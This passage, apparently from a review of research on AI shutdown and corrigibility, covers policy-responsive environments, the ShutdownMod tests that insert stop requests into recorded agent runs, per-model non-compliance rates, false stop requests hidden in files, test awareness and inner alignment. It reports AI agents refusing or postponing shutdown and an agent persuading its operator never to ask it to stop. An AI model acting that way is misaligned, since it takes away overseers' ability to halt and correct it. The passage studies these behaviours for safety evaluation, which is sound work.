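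In other problems the learner never settles on a policy. Suppose a traveller must choose between Damascus and Aleppo, and Death goes to the city where it expects to find the traveller. The best policy is to choose each city with equal probability. A learner that nearly always takes the action with the highest estimated value cannot do this, so it keeps switching between the two cities.

The reward in these problems can be entirely history-based, since the agent wants only the contents of the boxes. The policy matters because the environment responds to it. Something similar could happen with shutdown if operators give more valuable work to an agent when they can predict that it will stop on request. Refusing might gain the agent 5 each time, as taking both boxes does, even though an agent with a policy of refusing would get less valuable work and less reward overall. An ordinary learner would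 then learn to refuse. Hudson's performance theorem excludes such cases by assumption. Bell and colleagues expect most real environments to respond mainly to actions and only partly to policies.

A designer can also deliberately build an environment that responds to the policy. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes environments that contain a copy of the agent. One of them uses the copy at every step to compute what the agent would have done if every reward so far had been 0. This can measure behaviour in histories that never occur, provided the copy has had the same training as the agent.

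### Interrupting recorded runs

The log of a run without a shutdown request doesn't directly show how the agent would have responded to one, so someone has to make the request. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), which Thornley co-authored, does this by cutting off a recorded run at some point, inserting a request to stop and asking a language model to continue.

The six requests include a plain order to stop, a notice that the team has cancelled the task, and a warning that the model has used 95% of its budget. The model can stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature that shows whether the request comes from the authorised operator. Postponing, refusing or carrying on with the task counts as non-compliance.

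Biyani and colleagues took 50 tasks or sessions from each of three sources and made ten interruptions for every request, for a total of 63,000 tests across seven models. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks), and 1.4% on SWE-chat (real developers' conversations with coding agents).

The models varied widely around these averages. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2, including smaller experiments without the signature check. The last column covers runs in which the researchers hid a false request in a file or query result that the model read while working, so the correct response was to continue.

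| Model | Did not comply, with signature check | Did not comply, without it | Stopped for a hidden false request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

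When models had no way to check who sent a request, those that most often obeyed genuine stop requests were generally also easier to stop with false ones. A designer who measured only compliance would have ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro well above Fable 5.

Doubt about the sender explains only some of the failures. In SWE-chat, about 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had checked the signature and found it valid. In one benchmark test, Kimi K3 confirmed that a request was genuine but postponed stopping because it had finished its repair and not yet submitted it. On SWE-bench Verified, non-compliance rose from 0.3% near the start of the recorded runs to 1.2% near the end, so a test that always interrupted at the start would have missed most of it.

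Inserting a request is an intervention, so these tests come close to measuring obedience as Carey and Everitt define it. But their definition requires the agent to stop with probability 1, which no finite number of tests can establish. Four models complied in all 3,000 of their SWE-chat tests. If the tests were independent, this would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%, or 1,000 failures in a million requests. The evidence is weaker than that because the tests reuse 50 sessions and six requests.

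Models may also behave differently if they recognise a test. Two other language models rated how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. Their ratings averaged 0.79 for the SWE-chat tests, 0.81 for transcripts of real use, and at least 0.95 for the tests based on benchmarks. Recorded conversations, like those in SWE-chat, therefore make more convincing tests than benchmarks do, although the ratings do not measure what the tested models noticed.

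The test also starts too late to detect some forms of resistance. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that it would count an agent as fully compliant if the agent manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop, like the persuasive agent in the stop-button example. To detect persuasion, a test would have to begin before the operator has decided and compare what the operator does with and without the agent's influence.

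### The reward and the learned goal

All of these drawbacks would remain even if an agent pursued exactly the objective its designer wrote, which a trained network may not do. Everitt and colleagues analyze only what they call outer alignment, which concerns the objective used in training. Whether the trained system adopts that objective is a separate question, known as inner alignment.

In several recent experiments, training produced agents that often did not do what their reward favoured. In Hudson's gridworld, agents with a large reward for accepting shutdown mostly refused it. The language models that Cullen and colleagues trained in 2026 are more relevant to deployed systems, and they still usually accepted lower scores to influence when they shut down. In both cases the agents may have needed more or different training, so the results do not show that they had acquired some other goal.

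ShutdownMod does not settle this either, because it tests whether models resist shutdown to finish the task they are working on. Biyani and colleagues warn that a model that acquired a harmful goal in training might resist more.

The gap makes it harder to infer an agent's behaviour from its reward. A designer can write a policy-level objective that ranks complying first and still get an agent that resists, and an agent trained on a history-based reward may respect a shutdown request that never came up in training. A history-based reward gives the same score to both versions of the waiting can-collector, so what a trained robot does with a low battery depends on how its training generalises.

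The proofs about which rankings a reward can express hold despite the gap. They apply directly to a planner that computes the score and follows the best policy. For a trained network, they show which differences between policies can change the reward, and so which mistakes the reward can penalise during training. If two policies always get the same reward, the reward cannot favour the safer one, and the designer has to rely on generalisation or some other source of evidence.
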